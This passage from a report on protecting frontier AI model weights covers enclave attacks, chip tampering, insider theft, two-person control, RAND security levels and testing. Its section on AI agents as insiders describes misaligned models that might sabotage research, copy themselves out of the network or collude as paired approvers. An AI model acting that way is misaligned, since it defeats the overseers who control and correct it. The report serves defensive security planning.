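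The chipmakers replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models, the lists of attackers their products are meant to resist. Intel (2025) kept to this position after TEE.fail, which affected three generations of its server processors, including the Xeon 6 family in both Blackwell studies. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix. Nvidia acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

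A fix would be difficult in any case. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that new software or firmware couldn't repair the weakness, SecurityWeek reported, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that the encryption hardware in the processor has to change. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that needed physical access, even though the company considered that flaw out of scope too.

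Intel advised customers to keep servers in secure premises and to choose cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025). This advice is reasonable for a company that owns its building and vets its technicians, but much less helpful to a tenant who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator. Schneier makes this objection, writing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand.

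In a rented building, confidential computing should still help against a remote intruder on the host or a landlord's administrator working from an office, but it protects much less against a technician who can open the server. Technicians routinely replace failed memory modules, so a visit to a targeted server may attract no attention. A tenant with valuable weights therefore needs to control who opens its machines, for example by using locked cages and having its own staff present at every repair.

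Guarding one building isn't enough if the verifier accepts any genuine chip. An attacker could buy a server, extract its signing keys at leisure, and use them to make an unprotected machine elsewhere look trustworthy. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation as a defence against physical attacks. An operator can apply the idea by registering each chip's identity when installing it in a guarded hall, and refusing keys to all other chips. A stolen signing key would then be useful only if it came from a registered machine.

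### Tampering before delivery

Attestation depends on nobody having tampered with the chip during manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who altered the circuits at that stage could build in a hidden way around every other protection. The chip might still have a genuine key and correctly signed firmware, in which case its attestation would succeed.

The draft therefore calls for operators to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continually and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. It also calls for screening of developers who work on critical parts. Operators should inspect important components before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. The American government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chipmakers, could help with some parts, but private companies can use it only when working on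 government contracts.

For accelerators, the draft proposes testing a sample of each delivery. Testers check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. If a share f of the chips is bad and the operator tests n of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of 10,000 accelerators are bad, testing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a spy has altered a single accelerator, the chance is only 3%. Both figures assume that the test recognises every bad chip, but a chip with a hidden function that waits for a secret signal could pass. Sampling is therefore good for finding defective or counterfeit batches but poor for detecting a careful attack on a few machines.

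The operator can make such an attack harder by choosing at random, after delivery, which accelerators go into the weight enclave. If the enclave takes 500 of the 10,000, any one altered chip has a 5% chance of being among them. The supplier then can't direct a particular tampered chip to the weights, but a state that can alter thousands of chips would almost certainly get some into the enclave anyway.

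Buying from several suppliers protects availability, because a problem at one company doesn't stop all deliveries. But it can make the weights easier to steal. If an enclave contains accelerators from two makers and both kinds handle the weights, a thief needs a hidden way into only one maker's chips. Using two suppliers improves secrecy when an attacker has to defeat both products, as with the paired encryptors between sites. For accelerators, one well-examined supplier may protect secrecy better than two that the operator knows less well.

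Tamper-responsive parts protect against physical attacks during shipping or in the data centre. If sensors detect that someone has opened or drilled into a device, the device erases its keys. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, since the weights can be read from the cores and memory during a calculation.

False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. If each of 10,000 accelerators erased its keys by mistake once in ten years, the site would have nearly three such failures a day. The weights would survive elsewhere, but staff would have to examine each affected accelerator before giving it new keys, because restoring them automatically would defeat the purpose of erasing them.

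### What current accelerators lack

The next table compares the draft's main hardware requirements with Blackwell and with the Ascend-CC design, which is a research prototype.

| SL5 requirement | Nvidia Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in identity and attestation | Present | Present |
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory | Relies on the host processor | Present |
| The accelerator itself verifies code | Relies on the host processor | Present |
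| Approved operations can't combine to leak data | No mechanism | Checks the order of tasks |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Present on Nvidia's NVLink connections | Demonstrated on a single type of accelerator, without figures for linked chips |
| Protection against physical tampering | Outside the threat model | Assumes that the chip is trustworthy |

The draft dates from March 2026, and its account of Nvidia's products cites company documents from 2023 and 2025. The tests of May and June 2026 still paired Blackwell with a protected region on an Intel processor. The tests don't cover later accelerators, so a buyer of newer chips should recheck every row, preferably by testing samples.

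An operator may be able to compensate for one gap without waiting for new hardware. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining many small operations into larger programs and verifying that the larger programs can't leak data, alone or together. Engineers would have to repeat the verification whenever they changed a program, which would burden researchers who change their code every day.

Manufacturers have to design memory control and tamper resistance into a chip before production starts. The draft therefore tells companies to put these features in purchase contracts while the manufacturer is still planning the chip, which can be years before delivery. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for the first facilities in 2028 or 2029. A company that buys a few thousand chips probably can't change a manufacturer's plans alone, so several AI companies may have to ask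 for the same features together.

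## People and buildings

An accelerator that meets every requirement in the SL5 draft will still decrypt the weights for approved work, and people have to do that work. An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's technician. Most technical layers give little protection against insiders because they check each request against a list of permissions, and the insider has permission. An insider may use the correct password on a company laptop to open a file their job requires.

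Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated obtaining a company's know-how through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. An employee may leak know-how without anyone trying to steal it, by saying too much at a conference or over dinner.

The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of giving in to a bribe, a threat or temptation. If 1,000 people can reach the weights, the chance that at least one gives in within a year is 63%. If only 50 people can, the chance is about 5%.

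### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps accelerators run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the servers and the software that manages them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Soon after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai and told investors that it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

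The Wire China, an online news magazine, reported in its account of the trial that prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,200 documents totalling over 14,000 pages. The stolen secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

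The 14,000 pages Ding took contained know-how, so a limit on outbound data designed to protect model weights would hardly have slowed him down. If each page took up 200 kilobytes, they would all pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in just over six hours, and he had most of a year.

Google had many other controls, which the indictment lists in detail. (Prosecutors had a reason to make them sound strong, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.)

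| Google's control | Why it didn't stop Ding |
|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and badge readers | He worked there |
| Two-factor login and registered devices | He used his own account and his company laptop |
| Sensitive documents open only to staff who need them | His work involved these documents |
| Software that looks for leaks | His copies lacked the identifiers it relied on |
| A check for badge use in one place and a login from another | Google failed to flag the mismatch while he was in China |
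| An interview and a signed statement | He concealed the earlier uploads, and the investigator closed the case |

The mismatch is the most surprising failure, because the indictment describes an alert for that situation. While Ding was in China, an intern scanned his badge to make it look as though he was at the office. She testified that it was not uncommon for employees to do this for each other after Google told them to return to the office in 2023. If so, mismatches may have been so common that an alert about one meant little.

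He was also hard to find because Google's software logged about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, the 129 files he uploaded on the first day were about one event in 46,000.

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. Google already had records of the earlier uploads, but apparently nobody searched for them.

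He resigned on 26 December. A few days later, Google learned from an outsider that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of his own company. The Wire China reports that Google suspended his network access within an hour. Investigators then searched his history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have found only the last batch. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

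A former US defence official told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific", which seems too harsh given that the company had kept the records and acted quickly on the tip. But two simple rules would probably have exposed the insider earlier. After one suspicious transfer, investigators should search everything else the person has transferred, and they should look again if that person resigns soon afterwards.

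In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that he took the notes for his own use, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed them to anybody. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

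On 1 September, the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. A company with secrets worth billions probably can't rely on a sentence of this length to deter theft.

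### Two-person control

Ding could copy documents without anyone's help. Two-person control applies separation of privilege to staff by requiring a second authorised person for the most dangerous actions. Thiergart and colleagues want two-person control for both the weights and the keys that encrypt them.

An operator can enforce this by splitting a key. Suppose the key is the single digit 7. The system gives one custodian a random digit, say 9, and gives the other an 8, because 9 + 8 = 17 and the last digit of the sum is the key. Neither custodian learns anything about the key, since every digit from 0 to 9 is still equally likely. Real keys are far longer but can be split the same way. Cutting a password in half is much weaker, because each custodian then has only the other half to guess. A machine still has to combine the two parts, and an intruder who controls it gets the whole key, so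 it should be a tamper-resistant device.

Under separate approval, one engineer submits a request, and the system carries it out only after another engineer approves it. This does not require split keys. The second engineer has to see exactly what will run, because a summary written by the first could hide something harmful.

Both methods fail if the two people work together. If each of 50 custodians has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is about 0.1%. With 1,000 custodians it is 26%, so two-person control works much better in a small group. The calculation assumes that nobody recruits a colleague, which is less safe to assume when the same two people always work together, because they have plenty of time to learn that they share a grievance.

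The NIST guidance that the SL5 draft builds on therefore suggests rotating the duty. But if 50 custodians change partners at random every week, two who are colluding still have about a 66% chance of being paired at least once in a year, and if the rota is published, they will know when. It is safer for the system to choose the approver at random after the request arrives. An accomplice then has a one-in-49 chance of being chosen, and otherwise an honest colleague sees the request.

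An approver may also sign everything out of habit. Someone who receives 200 requests a day, nearly all harmless, would need almost seven hours to spend two minutes on each. If the approver examines only one request in ten, a lone thief has a 90% chance of getting past this check, and the records will still show two signatures. The best remedy is to require a second approval for far fewer actions. Occasional fake requests that nobody should approve will show whether approvers are reading what they sign.

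Rank can have the same effect as habit. Ding's intern scanned his badge because he asked her to, and a junior engineer may approve a manager's request for much the same reason. The person approving a request shouldn't depend on the person making it for work, pay or a reference.

In an emergency, waiting for a second person may be dangerous, so one person should be able to cut a server's power or stop a transfer. Restarting either can require two people.

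### Five levels of staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds to the checks and duties of the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A background form, a confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
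| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems, and restrictions after they leave |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Ding's main series of uploads lasted less than 12 months, so it could have fallen entirely between two screenings even at SenL-5. The limits on second jobs might not have stopped him either, because his employment agreement already restricted outside work and he didn't tell Google about his Chinese companies. Such rules mostly make it easier to dismiss someone after the company discovers the outside work.

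The background form is modelled on the one for American security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It can call referees, for example, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it can ever be enough against the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new laws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some measures at their two highest levels might need government help.

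This doubt seems justified, though government vetting has limits too. Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied secret files from the US National Security Agency. A foreign state can also recruit an employee who applied honestly years earlier. Vetting probably reduces the number of thieves, but a company still needs two-person control to guard against those that vetting misses.

Changes in an employee's behaviour may reveal more than their original job application. NIST cites compelling evidence that disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. But most people who quarrel with a manager never steal anything, so such behaviour should prompt a closer look at the employee's access records rather than an accusation.

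### From the fence to the rack

The physical part of the SL5 draft adapts the standard that American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secret information. Any machine with a network path to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area built to that standard.

Someone walking in from the road might come to a fence, then a guarded entrance to the building, then a controlled area around the Red Zone. The draft lets each site choose these outer layers.

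The walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone form a closed shell that also muffles speech. The draft forbids windows unless safety rules require them, and the openings for air ducts and power cables must not leave a gap in the shell.

People can enter only through a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors that can't both be open at once. They must prove their identity with more than a badge, and sensors check that nobody has followed them in. Someone who borrowed a colleague's badge, as Ding's intern did, should get no further than the vestibule.

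Inside, motion sensors monitor the room. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A vendor's technician needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything the technician does. Escorting technicians could be expensive in a cluster where hardware fails every day. If 20 repairs a day take an hour each and two cleared people attend every one, supervision takes 40 staff hours a day, the full working day for five people.

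Guards must answer an alarm within five minutes if the site uses open storage, where protected material is accessible outside a container. They have 15 minutes for closed storage, where the material is locked in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty, because a thief has to open the container first. Operators can't lock a running server in such a container, so a hall full of accelerators seems to need the five-minute limit, but a room for spare encrypted drives could use the longer one.

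A five-minute response time is hard to meet on a large site. Driving two kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour takes a guard four minutes, which leaves one minute to notice the alarm, set off and get through the doors. An intruder who only wants a single storage drive may already be leaving by then. The guards also have to react properly when they arrive, and not doing so was the main failure in the break-in at Y-12.

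### How computers leak radio signals

Rapidly changing electric current in a wire creates radio waves, as in a radio antenna. The current in a computer's wires switches billions of times a second, so every computer is also a weak, unintended transmitter. Its radio signals vary with the calculation it is running, so they can carry information across an air gap. The current it draws through its power cables also varies with the calculation. Engineers call such leaks emanations, and the US government calls its protective measures TEMPEST.

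A metal enclosure weakens the waves because they lose most of their energy in the metal. Thiergart and colleagues require shielding around the whole Red Zone and equipment that steadies the power supply. The shielded racks in the weight enclave have to weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies. The formula for decibels is

A = 10 × log₁₀(P₁ ÷ P₂)

where A is the weakening in decibels, P₁ is the signal's power without the shield and P₂ its power with it. At 100 decibels, only one part in 10 billion gets through. In open space, a receiver one metre from the rack would have to move about 100 kilometres away to lose as much of the signal. An open rack door or an unfiltered cable can undo most of this, so staff have to test the shielding after repairs.

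An attacker who reads a machine's radio signals is more likely to target encryption keys than model weights, because keys are much shorter. At one bit per second, reading a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes, while reading one terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. An operator that can't afford to shield every rack should probably start with the machines that handle keys.

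### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that does research inside an air-gapped network has an account, permissions and a reason to be there, so it fits the definition of an insider, and Guo and Tomlinson count it as one. The SL5 draft takes the same view, based on its main use case, a laboratory close to automating its own research, where protected models write and run experiments. According to the draft, a model that is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) or compromised by an outsider might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the network. The draft calls this a distinct form of insider threat.

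The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the defences against states largely cover these models too, and they expect later versions to address the problem more directly. Their argument is reasonable for technical controls, since a limit on outbound data works no matter who is sending it. It is much weaker for personnel controls, because an agent has no career history to check and isn't deterred by the threat of prison.

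Under two-person control, two copies of one model shouldn't count as independent approvers of each other's requests, because they are likely to make the same mistakes and may share the same aims. Rotating the copies doesn't solve this. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents were already communicating in ways nobody had planned, so collusion is a practical concern. At least one approver should be a person, although agents can produce requests much faster than people can read them.

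A company can record everything an AI agent does and test it with thousands of fake opportunities to steal. Employees would not tolerate this, so agents are easier to supervise than people in this respect.

### What these measures cost

Strict personnel security affects employees' private lives. It burdens those with family abroad more than their colleagues, since they may have to report foreign contacts constantly. NIST warns that using personnel records to look for potential thieves raises serious privacy concerns, and it recommends involving lawyers. A company can limit the harm by applying the strictest rules only to the few people who handle the model weights, which is another reason to keep that group small.

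Foreign researchers bear more of the burden. American clearances normally require citizenship, so a laboratory that relies on government vetting may have to keep many of its scientists away from its most important work. Nationality is also a poor way to identify thieves. If one of 1,000 foreign employees is stealing, excluding them all removes 999 honest people, and whoever recruited the thief can recruit a citizen next time. According to The Wire China, the US government's China Initiative led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin before it ended in 2022. Vetting each person for a particular job is slower, but it is fairer and probably more effective.

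Secrecy also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting know-how is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only part of the knowledge. At the highest levels, they also include limits on researchers' travel and communication. A researcher who can't discuss a problem with another team may spend months on something that team has already solved. Research at other companies also suffers. Google's researchers published the 2017 paper that many people credit with starting the current AI boom, and a laboratory under these rules would probably have kept it secret.

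The same controls can silence whistleblowers. An employee who copies documents to show that a model is dangerous looks the same to monitoring software as one who copies them for a competitor. The SL5 draft's restrictions on former custodians could also discourage warnings if companies word those restrictions broadly. American law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but a dangerous decision may be legal. A company could appoint an outsider with the necessary clearance to examine evidence inside the secure area. Any employee could then report a danger to this person without a manager's permission and without taking anything out of the building.

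## Security levels, standards and tests of strength

Outsiders who examine a secure area usually assess it against the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level should stop the corresponding class of attacker. RAND lists the measures a company would probably need to reach each level, including all those of the levels below.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Typical additions | Independent layers required |
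|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attacks | Two-factor login, commercial security products, access logs | None stated |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None stated |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
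| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, practice attempts to steal the weights | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

Each security level describes a result, and the measures listed for it are RAND's estimate of how to achieve that result. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The same measures can become less effective over time. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If ten criminals can soon do what took a hundred specialists in 2024, a company could carry out every SL3 measure and still be vulnerable to them.

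The definition of SL5 covers only "most" top-priority operations, so a site that meets it could still be breached. If a site has an 80% chance of stopping each operation and faces five independent ones, the chance that it stops all five is only 33%.

RAND's count of layers is useful only if the layers are independent. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, eight layers protect hardly any better than four. An assessor should therefore spend more time looking for accounts and suppliers that the layers share than counting layers.

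Strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences against another. If a company has excellent firewalls but leaves a second copy of the weights unguarded, the weights are still easy to steal. SL2 has such a gap by design. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

### How RAND judged the 38 routes

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights. Seven involve physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover, and five work through people, such as bribery. For each route, the researchers looked for evidence that somebody had used it against a real digital system. They kept a few that lacked public evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought them likely or because several experts said they knew of real cases.

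Experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score was for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

The 32 experts included six government specialists and 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND showed them provisional scores, asked them to concentrate on the ones they thought were wrong, and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are roughly the middle of the experts' opinions. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker if there was evidence that such attackers had carried it out.

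A defence against a route was first listed at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route. For example, if a route scored 1 for hobbyists, lone professionals and criminal gangs but 3 for a leading state-backed group, the defence first appeared at SL4.

This is a sensible way to collect knowledge that governments mostly keep secret. But people who see a provisional score tend to stay close to it, so the experts may have agreed less than the results suggest. The scores also describe attacks on a weakly defended company. They don't show how often the SL4 measures would stop an SL4 attacker, which also rests on expert judgement.

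The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that no more than the low tens of people should have access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some called an incredibly useful defence and others said were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

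Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a security measure works. Many experts independently recommended confidential computing as the next big improvement, but a year later researchers used cheap equipment to defeat the memory protection of server processors.

### RAND's newer levels and the SL5 draft

In a study of research know-how published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, based on the study's 44 routes. These levels build on those for weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company may still choose different levels for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for know-how, which would suit a company that expects thieves to mainly target the weights. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond ordinary good practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification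 of information and separation of networks.

RAND is also working on a standard for SL3. The programme for NIST's July workshop lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre (NIST, 2026), but RAND doesn't appear to have published the standard. It could prove more useful than anything written for SL5, because far more companies have to worry about criminals and insiders than about a major state's top-priority operations, and SL3 doesn't depend on hardware that nobody sells yet.

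The SL5 draft of March 2026 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded a year earlier. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre providers. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. Radio shielding, for example, would be hard to add to a hall full of running servers.

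Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one requires entrance vestibules at locations the organisation chooses, and the draft fills in every entrance and exit of the hardened area. Companies that already use the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add.

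The draft also lets each company decide which commands need two people and how suspicious a file must look before the screening software holds it back. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the draft while one was much stricter than the other. Later versions may close some of these gaps, since Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

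A company that did everything in version 0.1 still wouldn't reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that many other controls are necessary, and that they don't know whether private vetting, the detection of poisoned data or encrypted long-distance links can ever be good enough. The draft is most useful now to a company about to sign a contract for a building or chips.

### NIST's programme and the gaps in older standards

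NIST published the analysis by Guo and Tomlinson, officially SP 800-239, as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. It analyses threats and suggests solutions, so a company can learn from it but can't certify itself against it. A standard may follow. Tomlinson was due to present an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" at the July workshop for the NIST centre for AI, which ExecutiveGov now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Private companies generally have to follow NIST's guidance only when a law or contract requires it.

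Until a standard for AI data centres exists, auditors have to use general ones. The Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an audit scheme for companies that handle other people's data. None was designed for AI training. They don't define model weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and they provide no common vocabulary for events such as a stolen model or a sabotaged run. They also rarely recommend protecting unclassified sites against radio leaks.

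Because of these gaps, an auditor with a general checklist may confirm that the company encrypts its customer database but never ask how many checkpoints there are or who can read them. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that they include the training cluster.

The foundation suggests starting from the strictest baseline in the SP 800-53 family and recording every point where it doesn't fit an AI cluster. For instance, if traffic between accelerators is too fast to inspect, the company would write down what it does instead. This seems the best temporary solution, because it gives an outsider a list of weak points to examine.

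### What the companies have promised

When RAND wrote its 2024 study, AI companies' safety policies linked security to the dangers of a model but contained no concrete plans for security measures. The policies have since become more specific. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The framework also warns that the company may not follow these recommendations if its competitors don't adopt similar rules.

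The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists its own security controls and doesn't specify a RAND level. Anthropic also has its own standard, ASL-3, which it says it has applied since May 2025. ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3, but its scope excludes insiders who can get access to the model weights.

Companies can change their promises. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's current policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

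Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to postpone training the company's next model from November 2026 to January, partly to protect the weights better. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by its model Claude. This removes some suppliers from the trusted computing base, but programs written by one model may share the same mistakes.

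IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic will delay training further if it still finds its protections inadequate in January. The company will therefore judge its own progress, and outsiders could check its decision only if it published, before January, the tests the new clusters have to pass.

No outside organisation appears to have publicly found that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind has reached any particular RAND level. According to Zvi, the safety organisation METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Such a review examines a company's reasoning but doesn't show whether a thief could steal the weights.

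Independent examiners may be hard to find in such a small field. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular notes that its chief executive co-wrote RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues thank two more people from Irregular, along with security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their knowledge improves the documents, but a company that wants to convince sceptics should also invite testers who didn't help to write them.

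### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 offers a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter has to name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This goal is roughly equivalent to SL3, but the code doesn't require companies to meet a RAND level.

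California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply by carrying out modest plans. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so the state may never learn of a quiet theft by a competitor or a spy through these reports.

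Neither law requires a test in which someone tries to steal the weights. Amodei's proposals go further. Mathur reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who can block a model's training as well as its release.

### Five ways to test a defence

| Method | What happens | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | An auditor compares records and settings with a list | The listed controls exist | Whether they would stop an attacker |
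| Penetration test | Specialists search agreed systems for ways in | Those systems lack the flaws that the specialists can find | How staff react, or the state of other systems |
| Red-team exercise | A team imitates an attacker with a goal, usually without warning most staff | The site can notice and stop this kind of attack | What a stronger attacker could do |
| Theft test | A team tries to get a harmless file as large as the weights out of the site | The tested routes leak slowly, or staff stop the transfer in time | What would happen on routes nobody tried |
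| Incident record | The company counts the breaches it knows of | It has noticed few successful attacks | How many attacks it missed |

RAND requires harder tests at higher security levels. SL1 requires only internal reviews, and SL2 adds outside reviews. SL3 adds a well-funded outside red team that can read the designs and code and also acts as an insider. At SL4, people and automated tools repeatedly try to steal the weights.

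An audit is the only method here that can cover a whole site. A red team that gets in through an office laptop may never look at the cooling controllers or the spare drives, but an auditor with a good checklist will ask about both. However, a company can pass an audit and still be easy to steal from, which is why audits have a poor reputation among penetration testers.

A penetration test produces a list of flaws, and the length of that list is easy to misread. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number shows effort and also how much there was to fix, but not how much is left. Two separate teams can give a rough estimate of the remainder:

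N ≈ A × B ÷ C

where N is the total number of flaws, A and B are the numbers that each team finds, and C is the number found by both. If one team finds 100 flaws and the other 80, with 40 in common, the total is about 200. Together they have found 140, so about 60 remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely if both use the same AI model to search.

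A failed red-team attack provides only limited reassurance. If each of ten independent attempts had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. A company would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a 1% chance of success with 95% confidence, and no company is likely to pay for 300 serious exercises.

The result also applies only to attackers like the testers. A team of ten working for three months puts 2.5 person-years into the attack. RAND's fourth class of attacker can put 100 person-years into one operation, 40 times as much, and the fifth class can put in thousands. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't extort an employee, storm the building or tamper with chips at the factory. A red-team exercise can therefore show that a site is below SL4 but can hardly prove that it has reached SL5.

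Companies can partly solve this problem by giving testers access that could take an attacker years to gain, such as an engineer's password, an administrator's laptop or control of one server inside the weight enclave. If the testers still can't get the test file out, that is some evidence that the defences would hold against stronger attackers too.

The theft test is probably the most useful of the five for protecting weights, because it measures the loss the company wants to prevent. The file should contain random numbers, so a successful test leaks nothing. The testers record how much gets out, when the first alarm goes off and when somebody stops the transfer. A company could publish these three figures without revealing how its defences work.

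"Red-teaming" in a company's announcement can mean testing for misuse by customers rather than for theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". The company's automated system looks for ways to get information about biological weapons past the model's filters. Passing this test doesn't show that the model's weights are protected from theft.

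### Why a clean record proves little

A company that knows of no breach may have strong defences, or it may have missed the breach. Bayes' theorem shows how much the silence is worth:

P(breached | none known) = b × (1 − d) ÷ [b × (1 − d) + (1 − b)]

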